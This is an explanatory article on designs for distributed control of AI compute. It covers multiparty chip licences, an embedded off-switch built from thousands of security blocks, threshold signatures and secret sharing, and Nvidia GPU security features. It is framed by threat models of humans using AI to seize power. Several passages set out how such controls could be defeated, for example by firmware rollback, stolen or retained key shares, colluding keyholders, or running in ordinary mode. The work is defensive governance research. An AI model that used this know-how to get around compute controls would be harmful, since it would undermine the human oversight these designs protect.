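# Distributed control of AI compute: designs that stop any one actor from running frontier AI alone

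## What distributed control of AI compute means

Distributed control of AI compute means arranging chips, cryptographic keys, sites or ownership so that no single person, company or government can run the largest AI workloads without the consent of others. Compute here means the processing power of AI chips, as well as the chips themselves and the data centres that house them. The largest workloads, called frontier-scale, need thousands of advanced chips, either to train a new model or to run very many copies of an existing one. No known frontier cluster works under shared control. There are a handful of proposals, some security features that chipmakers built for other purposes, and institutions in other fields that already divide keys or ownership among parties with reason to distrust each other.

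Today the operator of a cluster decides what it runs, and a large cluster can do the work of many people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of about 7 million workers on the tasks AI could then perform. The uncertainty range was wide, from 400,000 to around 300 million, because the estimate depends on a rough conversion between the text a model generates and the thinking a person does in a day. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

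The hardware has grown since. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) using the best models of the time. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million agents at once. This is a world total, but a company with a tenth of that capacity could run 3 to 17 million agents, and its leaders would not have to win their cooperation.

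### The threat model

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why this matters politically. Even dictators need soldiers to obey and officials to carry out orders, and their reluctance has been a check on power throughout history. AI that surpasses top human experts and can replace those people would remove that check. The paper identifies three risk factors. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, someone inside an AI company could build in loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a few people could gain "exclusive access" to superhuman capabilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

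Control of compute most directly affects exclusive access. Forethought expects access to narrow both between AI projects and inside them. Rising costs will leave fewer projects at the frontier, automated research could widen the leading project's advantage, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one national programme. Inside a project, staff will probably lose access to the most dangerous models while a chief executive or head of state demands access, citing productivity or national security. Senior figures also influence how the project allocates its compute, so they can direct more of it to their own purposes.

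All of this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, as the paper acknowledges. Its proposed remedies are largely institutional: independent boards, contracts that let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous deployments, and a possible requirement that several people approve any use of a model without guardrails. Distributed control of compute would build the need for consent into the computing system itself, so that a leader could not waive it by changing company policy.

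### Why compute is a point of control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote the standard account, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They give four reasons for thinking that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people AI also needs.

Compute is detectable, because a frontier cluster fills large buildings and draws as much power as a town. It is excludable, because a chip running one person's job cannot run another's at the same time, and whoever has the chip can unplug it, whereas a published algorithm cannot be withdrawn. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Few companies can make it. In 2024 a single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Chip design is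 concentrated too. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. A rule about what chips must contain would therefore need the cooperation of only a few firms.

Excludability lets a regulator keep chips from a dangerous buyer, but it also lets an owner deny everyone else access. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Distributed control is meant for those who already have chips, whereas export controls and customer checks deal with people who should not get them.

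Some of this leverage is eroding. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and developers are learning to spread training over distant sites. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Sastry and colleagues argue that whoever has the most compute will still produce the most capable models, as long as increasing scale keeps improving them. Their argument supports distributed control, which aims to stop any one actor from holding an overwhelming advantage over the others.

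### Training a model and running it

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by passing huge amounts of data through it. The weights are stored in a file. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading that file onto chips and having the model answer questions or carry out tasks. One copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, by a 2024 estimate, so a training run takes far more compute than any single use. But the uses add up to a large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents is also growing faster than raw compute, 4.6-fold against 2.6-fold in a year.

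Regulation has concentrated on training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI. Sastry and colleagues defend focusing on development because deployments are hard to find, since a thief can copy a model's weights and run them on a few machines.

The reasoning is sound for theft but fits the coup scenario badly. A chief executive who misuses a model already has the weights, but he needs to run a very large number of copies at once. A lock that covers only training gives no protection once training ends. The danger of unilateral use comes at least as much from running models as from training them.

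Running AI models at scale takes the same conspicuous data centres as training them. A few dozen chips in a basement will escape any scheme of this kind, which may be tolerable if the worry is the size of an AI workforce. Timing is a harder problem, because several parties can approve a training run before it starts, but a deployment lasts for months and its chips can switch from customer service to hacking within an hour. Approval to run models therefore has to expire or be limited to particular uses.

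### The 2024 proposal for a shared start switch

Sastry and colleagues also sketched a way to share control of large amounts of compute. Several parties, or a governing third party, would hold a "start switch" and use it through digital votes and vetoes. The scheme would rely on multisignature protocols, which require signatures from more than one party. Makers would modify the chips and their software so that processing began only after every party had signed the workload. Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as holders. As a precedent, they cite permissive action links, the locks that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon.

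The sketch is only a few paragraphs long. It is presented as speculative and as something that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify. Two years later Ansari gave multiparty control the lowest of four feasibility ratings and found no prototype. Nobody had settled how to manage the keys, who would choose the signatories, what should happen when one fails to respond, or how much delay the approvals would add.

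Later descriptions of the idea are also narrower. The 2024 text covers the "most risky training runs and inference jobs". Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes shared control over the start of a frontier training run, and Ansari likewise lists the mechanism under training. Under this narrower version, a company could train a model with the other parties' approval and then deploy ten million copies of it without their approval.

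Sastry and colleagues say such a switch could either spread power or concentrate it, depending on the details of its design. It makes it harder for a lone actor to do something with huge consequences for everyone else, but it also gives every holder of a veto enormous power over technical progress. Veto power differs in kind from the power to run AI alone, since a veto cannot by itself set an AI workforce to work. But a veto holder can still sell a signature for money or political concessions, or refuse one to slow a competitor.

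Voters also need to know what they are voting on, but the details of a training run are among a company's most valuable secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Ansari, citing earlier work, notes that these proofs are computationally inefficient at the scale of AI training.

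### Keys, signatures and m-of-n authorization

A digital signature depends on two matched numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, a short string of data. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Calculating the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computation.

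For AI compute, the message would specify the program to be run, the number of chips and the end date. The chips would store the approving parties' public keys and run the program only if the signatures were valid. Anyone can copy a signature, so an operator could try to reuse last month's approval. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) prevents this with nonces, random numbers that tie each licence to a single request.

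A system can require every keyholder's signature, or it can use m-of-n authorization, in which any m of the n keyholders can approve an action and fewer than m cannot. An m-of-n system can collect and count m separate signatures, or it can use a threshold signature, a single ordinary-looking signature that m keyholders produce jointly without ever assembling the whole key in one place.

Raising m makes it harder for one actor to seize control of the compute but easier to block its use. An actor must control m keys to approve workloads alone. Blocking them requires n − m + 1 keyholders to withhold their signatures, since that leaves only m − 1. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of keyholders, raising m by one means that seizure takes one more keyholder and obstruction takes one fewer. With five keyholders, a 3-of-5 rule takes three to seize and three to block, while the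 all-parties rule of the 2024 sketch, 5-of-5, takes five to seize and one to block. Adding keyholders can improve both numbers, but only if the new keyholders are independent, because five agencies of one government act as a single keyholder once its leader gives an order.

This arithmetic applies only to machines that check signatures. Someone who can replace the public keys stored in a chip, or buy chips that do not check signatures, does not need anyone else's private key.

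### What the parties can share

Signatures of this kind divide the permission to run frontier AI among several parties. The parties can also divide the model weights, the physical sites or the ownership, and what one actor holds alone depends on which of these they divide.

If several parties must cooperate to decrypt a model's weights, someone who seizes the cluster gets the chips but not that model. That person can still use the chips to run a freely available model or train a new one. The protection also weakens once the parties have decrypted the weights, because the chips need a usable copy to run the model.

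Splitting a cluster across sites in several countries needs no cryptography, because each host can turn off its own share. But a host can also keep its share running after the others object, and a third of a very large cluster is still large. Frontier training needs heavy, constant communication between chips, so losing two of three sites hurts it badly. Separate copies of a finished model need to communicate much less with each other, so splitting the sites protects less against running models at scale than against training them.

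Shared ownership is the most familiar and least technical arrangement. It consists of shares, board seats and votes under a treaty. It relies on law for enforcement, so a co-owner who loses physical control of a data centre has to go to court. Owners also don't necessarily decide what the chips do. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI points out, and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A cloud company can cut off an AI developer's access, which provides some check, but the rental arrangement doesn't stop the cloud company from running its own models on the same chips.

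### Capture, deadlock and state coercion

Three tests apply to every arrangement of this kind. The capture test is whether one actor can bypass the arrangement or gain enough keys, chips or votes to act alone, including by theft, bribery or secretly changing the software that checks the signatures.

The opposite failure is deadlock, in which so many keyholders refuse, disappear or lose their keys that nobody can approve anything. OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users, so a stoppage would do real harm. Operators will therefore want an emergency override, but whoever controls it could use it to capture the system.

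Distributed control must also withstand a state that uses force or law. A government can occupy a building, imprison a keyholder or order a company to sign, and the agreement may depend on that government's own courts for enforcement. Governments are also awkward participants, because Sastry and colleagues list regulators among the possible keyholders, while Forethought lists heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Ansari observes that many countries would not accept a remote off-switch controlled by a single government. When he wrote, designs that spread control of the switch across independent jurisdictions existed only as concepts.

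Perhaps no arrangement can hold out indefinitely against a major power that has the chips on its territory. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but it expects many would-be usurpers to act only if they already have the means. Ansari would settle for hardware that reveals tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than require hardware that nobody can break. Under that standard, a design's effectiveness depends on how soon the other parties would learn of a seizure and whether they would still have anything left to withhold.

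## The embedded off-switch: chips that need a licence signed by several parties

Keyholders can stop a chip by refusing to sign only if the chip needs their signatures to run, so the signature check has to sit where the chip's owner cannot remove it. Petrie's embedded off-switch builds thousands of copies of the check into the chip. In the published design, an authorizer issues the licences, but several parties could jointly fill that role without any change to the chip.

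### Offline licensing, the earlier design

The idea grew out of export controls. In January 2024, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, and at the Washington think tank CNAS proposed that AI chips should work only with an up-to-date digital licence. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the licence is a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much like product keys for commercial software. RAND called its version offline licensing. According to Ansari, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance under RAND's scheme.

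*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that chipmakers could deliver through an update to the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, or just under six days at two billion cycles a second. At start-up, the chip checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the identity number is its own, and accepts only a serial number higher than the last one it used. It then counts down the cycles and halts at zero.

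Petrie estimated that this licence check could be deployed on existing chips within a year, but a single successful attack would defeat it. The check is in the firmware, so whoever can sign new firmware, normally the chipmaker, can remove it. An attacker who can rewrite the chip's record of used licences can reuse one licence indefinitely. Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can issue any number of licences. To guard against that theft, Petrie suggested requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, to sign each licence.

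Other proposals tend to assume a single authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a pause button for AI, run by a central authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes licences from "some authority" for particular actions, such as very large training runs. Ansari notes that its designers also considered requiring approval from all or a majority of a defined set of governments.

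### How the embedded off-switch works

Petrie's 2025 design moves the check out of the firmware and into the circuitry. Designers would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block works independently of the rest:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the block does no work.
2. The block generates a nonce of 128 random bits. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authorizer.
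3. The authorizer signs each nonce with a private key. The signed reply is the licence.
4. The block checks the licence against a public key that the designer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid and matches the nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it performs, and stops at zero.

Each block also does a small piece of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to the first bit of an address. When blocks stop, those operations fail and the chip's results become useless.

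The blocks are tiny. Most of the circuitry checks signatures under ECDSA, a widely used signature standard, and engineers have built ECDSA circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, a block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of its area.

Nonces are long enough that repeats are not a practical concern. Petrie imagines a million chips with a thousand blocks each, where every block receives two licences a day for five years. That comes to 3.65 trillion licences (the paper gives a figure ten times too high because of a multiplication error), and the chance that a new nonce would match an old licence is about 1 in 10^26.

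Engineers call this a deadman's switch, because the chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its licence. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. It also suits shared control, because someone who seizes a cluster and cuts its network cables can use the chips only until their allowances run out, unless the keyholders renew them.

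The blocks count operations regardless of the program, so the switch covers running models as well as training them. But the licence doesn't specify a workload, so keyholders could decide whether the chips run and for how long, while the operator alone would decide what they run. Petrie leaves licences for specific models or approved workloads to future work.

A chip licensed for a set number of operations keeps its allowance while it sits idle with the power on, so an owner could build up a reserve before a planned seizure. Licences with a time limit would prevent this. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) uses signed "execution leases" that lapse at a set time, in a scheme for chips that must keep proving their location over a radio link. An earlier scheme erased a chip's key after one failed check. Because a chip in the right place would still fail about one check in a thousand,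 *5G CATS* lets the chip pause instead and resume after the next successful check. Shared licensing needs the same tolerance, or one late signature could permanently disable a data centre. Rajaraman and colleagues tested the radio timing in simulation and have not built a chip.

### Why thousands of blocks favour the defender

Computer security usually favours attackers, who need only one weakness while defenders must cover them all. Petrie's design reverses this for physical attacks. Bypassing one block achieves nothing while thousands of others still stop their parts of the chip from working, and every attempt risks damaging circuits that the attacker needs.

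Suppose an attacker can bypass a block 99.9% of the time, and any failure ruins the chip. The chance of bypassing all 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If bypassing half of them were enough, the chance would still be only 0.7%. The attacker must then repeat this on thousands of chips, because Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more.

An attacker might disturb the chip's voltage or fire a laser at it to make a circuit skip the signature check, but such glitches are unreliable even against one target. A focused ion beam can cut and rewire individual circuits, but most common models are too coarse for the smallest features of an advanced AI chip. Petrie would also place the security transistors right beside the ones that do useful work.

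Redundancy doesn't protect against a flaw that all the blocks share. A mistake in the signature circuit, a stolen private key or a mathematical break of ECDSA would open every block at once. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks would use signatures that resist quantum computers. Others would use AES, an encryption method in which the chip and the authorizer hold the same secret key. A third kind would need no cryptography. It would store 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to reveal the 50 that the nonce selects. After five years of monthly licences, half the bits might be public. A forger would then have to guess about 25 of the 50, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

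Ansari points out that the blocks are physically vulnerable because they lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A sealed enclosure is easier to harden but concentrates the risk in one component. The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks chips on its own territory as only the "ambitious" case, but that case matters most for a seizure of power by a government.

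### What the design leaves open

The embedded off-switch is still only a design. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. New chips take years to design and longer to replace the old ones, so a government or company could keep a large stock of chips without blocks for some time. Petrie also acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate users from running their chips.

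Petrie leaves who authorizes the chips outside the paper's scope, but suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement in a footnote. In practice, the chip's designer and manufacturer first choose the public key, and a government with power over those companies could have them wire in its own key. Petrie proposes that auditors check the design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. This should expose a substituted key, as long as the auditors are independent and choose the sample themselves.

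Nvidia rejects the whole approach. In *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, it argues that kill switches create "single points of failure", and cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for officials. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) also treats Clipper as a warning, but concludes that good designs can avoid its faults. Splitting the signing key would remove one single point of failure, but a bug common to all the blocks would be another, which no arrangement of keyholders can fix.

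Slowing unlicensed chips instead of stopping them would make mistakes less harmful. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, slowed parts of a simulated Nvidia A100's memory system, which cut the chip's performance by up to 80%. If the keyholders deadlocked, hospitals and businesses would still have slow AI. But throttling would also leave a usurper with usable computing power, because 100,000 chips running at a fifth of their speed still do the work of 20,000.

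### Splitting a secret into shares

The authorizer's private key is a number, and in 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a number among several people. His method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Take a secret of 7 and a rule that any two of three holders can recover it. Choose a random slope, say 4, to get the line 7 + 4x. Do all the arithmetic modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. The holders receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

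- Holder 1 gets 7 + 4 = 11.
- Holder 2 gets 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves 2.
- Holder 3 gets 7 + 12 = 19, which leaves 6.

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Holders 1 and 2 subtract their values to get the slope, 2 − 11 = −9, which is 4 modulo 13. They then go back one step from holder 1's value to get the secret, 11 − 4 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 get a slope of 6 − 2 = 4 and go back two steps from holder 2's value to get 2 − 8 = −6, which is also 7 modulo 13. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and their values differ by 6 − 11 = −5, which is 8 modulo 13. They halve this to get a slope of 4, which again gives 7 as the secret.

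A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 11 at x = 1, but exactly one such line exists for each of the 13 possible secrets. For an m-of-n rule, the method replaces the line with a polynomial of degree m − 1, a curve that m points determine. For real keys, a prime number about 77 digits long takes the place of the number 13.

### Signing without assembling the key

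Splitting the key this way protects it in storage, but to sign a licence the holders would have to reassemble it on a computer. Whoever controlled that computer could keep a copy and sign alone from then on, a risk that threshold signatures avoid.

They are simplest with Schnorr signatures, a relative of ECDSA. A lone signer with private key s picks a random number r. Software calculates a number c from the message, the public key and a public value derived from r. The main part of the signature is

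z = r + c × s.

The formula multiplies the key only by a public number, so the holders can each calculate a piece of z and add the pieces without anyone calculating the key. In the example, the secret equals 2 × (share 1) − 1 × (share 2), since 22 − 2 = 20, which is 7 modulo 13. The weights 2 and −1 depend only on which holders take part. Suppose c is 5, and each holder adds a random number to hide its share. Holder 1 picks 3 and calculates 3 + 5 × 2 × 11 = 113, which is 9 modulo 13. Holder 2 picks 8 and calculates 8 − 5 × 2 = −2, which is 11 modulo 13. The pieces add up to 20, or 7 modulo 13. A lone signer with key 7 and random number 3 + 8 = 11 would get 11 + 5 × 7 = 46, which is also 7 modulo 13.

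*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a full protocol for signing with a split key. The key holders first exchange public values derived from their random numbers, then send their pieces of the signature to a coordinator, who adds them up. Each holder uses two random numbers, which blocks a forgery attack that worked against earlier schemes.

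Petrie's blocks check ECDSA signatures, which are harder to produce jointly. The ECDSA formula divides by the random number, so the holders have to multiply secret values as well as add them, which takes more elaborate protocols. Such protocols exist and produce ordinary ECDSA signatures, so the chip needs no modification.

Petrie's scenario of a million chips with a thousand blocks each, licensed twice a day, requires two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not review each one, so the keyholders' computers would have to sign automatically, following a policy such as "these chips, until Friday". An attacker who altered the signing software on enough of those computers could then obtain valid licences without stealing any keys.

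### Creating the key and changing the keyholders

If one person creates the key and hands out shares, that person knows the key. Distributed key generation avoids this by having the holders create the shares together. Suppose the three holders privately choose the lines 3 + x, 1 + 2x and 3 + x. Each sends every other holder the value of their line at that holder's position, then adds the values they receive to the value of their own line at their own position. Holder 1 gets 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, holder 2 gets 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, which is 2 modulo 13, and holder 3 gets 6 + 7 + 6 = 19, which is 6 modulo 13. These are the same shares of 7 + 4x as before, but nobody chose the 7 or ever saw it. Real protocols add checks to catch a participant who sends inconsistent values. For AI chips, the keyholders would have to do this before manufacture, because the public key is built into the circuit.

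The public key in the chip stays the same even when keyholders resign, governments fall or agencies close. Resharing replaces the shares without changing the secret. The holders jointly add a random line that passes through zero, say 5x, to the old line, 7 + 4x, to get 7 + 9x. Working modulo 13, the new shares are 3, 12 and 8, and the secret is still 7. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong secret. For example, holder 1's old share, 11, and holder 2's new share, 12, give 10. To bring in new people, enough of the old holders to recover the secret each split their own share among the newcomers.

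Resharing requires the cooperation of m existing holders, so a deadlocked group cannot use it to break the deadlock. It also depends on the old holders deleting their shares. Two former holders who secretly keep the shares 11 and 2 can still recover the secret, 7, and then license every chip with that public key for as long as it works.

### Separate signatures as an alternative

A chip could instead store each keyholder's public key and count the valid signatures. One circuit can check the signatures one after another, so this should mainly add stored keys, a counter and some checking time. It would still require changing Petrie's block.

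The advantage of separate signatures is accountability, because they show who approved a licence. A threshold signature looks the same whichever keyholders made it. If three of five keyholders conspire to rebuild a shared key and give it to a president, the president's licences will look like the committee's. With separate signatures, every such licence would identify the conspirators. A group using threshold signatures would have to keep its own record of who signed, which would not expose conspirators because they would not record their involvement.

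Threshold signatures make it easier to replace keyholders, because the chip's public key stays the same. A list of keyholders wired into a chip is permanent, and if enough of them lose their keys, the chip becomes unusable. Designers could combine the two methods by wiring in one public key for each participating country and letting each country split its own private key among its officials. The chip would then show which countries had approved a licence, and each country could replace its officials by resharing its key.

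### Standards for threshold cryptography

Cryptographers are developing these tools for general use, mostly without AI chips in mind. FROST is specified in an informational document from an internet research group, not in a formal standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is running a wider process. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit threshold versions of ECDSA, AES and other standard methods, with working code and security proofs. The resulting signatures must pass the ordinary verification test, as an unmodified chip would require.

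The call is less strict about deadlock. Submitters must prove that their schemes protect the key against participants who actively cheat, but Brandão and Peralta accept schemes in which a cheating participant can make a signing session fail, provided availability is not critical to the intended use. Availability is clearly critical for AI licences, so keyholders would need a scheme, such as FROST, with a procedure for identifying the saboteur so that the others can start again without them.

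NIST plans to disallow ECDSA and other signatures vulnerable to quantum computers by 2035, and a chip with ECDSA wired in cannot switch to another scheme. At least three teams have proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature that NIST has standardised. By October 2026, NIST had held three preview rounds for threshold schemes, which drew 26, 10 and 24 proposals. It had not confirmed the deadline for full submissions, originally planned for that month, and its first report is due around 2027.

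### Choosing how many keyholders must sign

The right values of m and n depend on how likely keyholders are to fail. Suppose that, over some period, each has a 10% chance of falling under one attacker's control and a 10% chance of being unavailable, and that these events are independent. The attacker must control at least m keyholders to capture the system, and the system deadlocks if at least n − m + 1 are unavailable.

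| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |

Under a 3-of-3 rule, an attacker with a 10% chance of getting each key has a 0.1% chance of getting all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each keyholder is available 90% of the time, all three are available 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the group is deadlocked the other 27%. A 2-of-3 rule deadlocks far less often but is 28 times as likely to be captured. A 5-of-7 rule is about 160 times less likely to be captured than a 2-of-3 rule, and slightly less likely to deadlock.

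Short absences matter less than the table suggests. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that chips can keep running while someone restores a lost connection. The parties need to agree in advance on expiry rules for long absences and deliberate refusals.

A thief can accumulate stolen shares over time. If the 10% chance of compromise applies to each year, each keyholder has a 41% chance of being compromised within five years. If the thief keeps every stolen share, the chance of capture under 5-of-7 rises from 0.02% to about 11% over that period. If the holders reshare every year and destroy the old shares, the thief has to start again each year, and the five-year chance of capture stays below 0.1%.

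The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose each keyholder's 10% includes a 2% chance of an event that compromises all seven at once, such as a flaw in signing software they all use or an order from a government with power over all of them. The chance of capture is then at least 2%, more than a hundred times the figure in the table. To reduce it, the keyholders would have to use different software, and the group would have to be chosen so that no single government could compel them all.

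## Nvidia's data-centre GPUs: the security features that exist today

A chip controlled by several keyholders must prove its identity, refuse altered software and report what it is doing. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) already do part of this. The relevant generations are Hopper (which includes the H100), its successor Blackwell, and Vera Rubin, the newest. Nvidia designed their security features to keep customers' data private and to keep tampered software off the chips, but shared control would require each feature to do something different.

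### Identity keys and secure boot

Each GPU holds its own private key and a certificate in which Nvidia vouches for the matching public key. When the chip signs a message, anyone can trace the certificate back to Nvidia and conclude that a genuine Nvidia chip sent it. This lets customers detect counterfeit or substituted hardware.

Under shared control, a licence could name the exact chips it covers. But the parties would have to trust Nvidia not to certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, because software with such a key could pass for a GPU and send any report its owner liked. They would also need a full list of the chips Nvidia has sold, since identity keys don't reveal unregistered clusters.

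Secure boot protects the firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the sequence, based partly on a post by an Nvidia engineer on the company's developer forum. Code fixed permanently in the GPU checks the signature on the firmware of a small security processor. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip also checks it. The security processor then starts the processor that manages the GPU, and the boot sequence continues from there. Some of the handover happens inside the chip, where outsiders can't observe it.

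Nvidia's secure boot is meant to stop attackers from installing malicious firmware. Shared control would need the same mechanism to protect the code that counts the keyholders' signatures, so that nobody could start the chip without that code. Secure boot could do this now, but it accepts any firmware that Nvidia has signed. Some of that firmware comes with ordinary driver updates, so a rule requiring the keyholders' signatures would be easy to add or remove.

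### Attestation

A GPU can also measure its firmware by calculating a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. In attestation, the GPU signs these measurements and sends them to someone else to check. Cloud customers use attestation to confirm the state of a rented machine before they send it any data.

Nvidia also uses attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia says its attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that the company creates along with the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

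The parties to a shared cluster would need to know which program the chips were running and whether the firmware was genuine, and they would need reference values they had verified themselves. Some of this is already possible. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a joint report that covers the GPU and the protected software on the machine's main processor. The parties could require this software to include a program that checks their signatures before passing any work to the GPUs.

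However, the measurements cover software as it loads, so an approved program keeps the same fingerprint whatever its operator later uses it for. Attestation also doesn't prevent a program from running by itself, so the parties would still need something to withhold if an attestation report was wrong or missing.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing means running a job inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. CPUs supported this first, and *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) identifies Hopper as the first GPU family to do so.

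According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), an H100 can provide this protection only if the host's AMD or Intel processor has its own trusted execution environment. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, and Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. A hospital, for example, can then run a model on patients' records without letting the cloud company read them.

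Shared control has a different purpose, because the operator may be the party that the rules are meant to restrain. Encryption that hides a hospital's records from a cloud company also hides an operator's work from the other keyholders. Confidential computing could still help protect the signature-checking program from the operator's administrators, or keep a model's weights encrypted until several parties release them.

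The larger difficulty is that the operator can leave confidential-computing mode switched off. An H100 trains and runs models well in ordinary mode, so an operator who dislikes the rules inside the protected environment can work outside it with a freely available or stolen model. To prevent this, the chip would have to block all large jobs in ordinary mode.

Relying on Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia does not divide power, because it gives no one a veto. It also gives attackers another target, since the data passes through both companies' chips and an attacker who defeats either company's protection can read it. In Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia makes the main processor too.

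### Performance counters and links between chips

The H100 already has counters for much of what a meter would need to measure. Ansari lists floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips. Engineers use these counters to find faults and speed up programs. A regulator could adapt them by adding circuitry that stops the chip when a count reaches the maximum allowed by the chip's licence.

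Ansari considers this the cheapest route to metering and the weakest against a determined adversary, because the counters are accessible through firmware and Nvidia designed them for debugging. He would use them for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies. Shared control would need counters that firmware can't falsify or reset. It would also need a way to add up the counts from thousands of chips, because a busy GPU looks much the same whether it is working alone or as one of 100,000.

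One way to tell the difference is to control the connections between chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that encrypted links could limit how many AI chips work together. Blackwell's links are encrypted for secrecy, so enforcing a limit would also require each chip to exchange keys only with chips on an approved list. Like splitting a cluster across sites, this cap would restrict training more than deployment.

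### Who signs the firmware

If Nvidia issued an update that required three of five keyholders to approve every large workload, the rule would consist of some firmware and five stored public keys. Nvidia could later sign another version that removed the rule or replaced the keys, without any keyholder's agreement. The chips would accept it because secure boot checks who signed the firmware, not what the firmware does.

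An operator could also remove the rule without new firmware from Nvidia, by reinstalling an older version that lacks it. Older versions still carry a valid Nvidia signature, so the chip would accept them unless it kept a version counter that only increases.

Attestation would offer only limited protection. Nvidia's service would approve the new firmware because Nvidia had issued it. Keyholders with their own reference values would notice the changed fingerprint, unless Nvidia could also rewrite the code that takes the measurements and make the chip report the old fingerprint.

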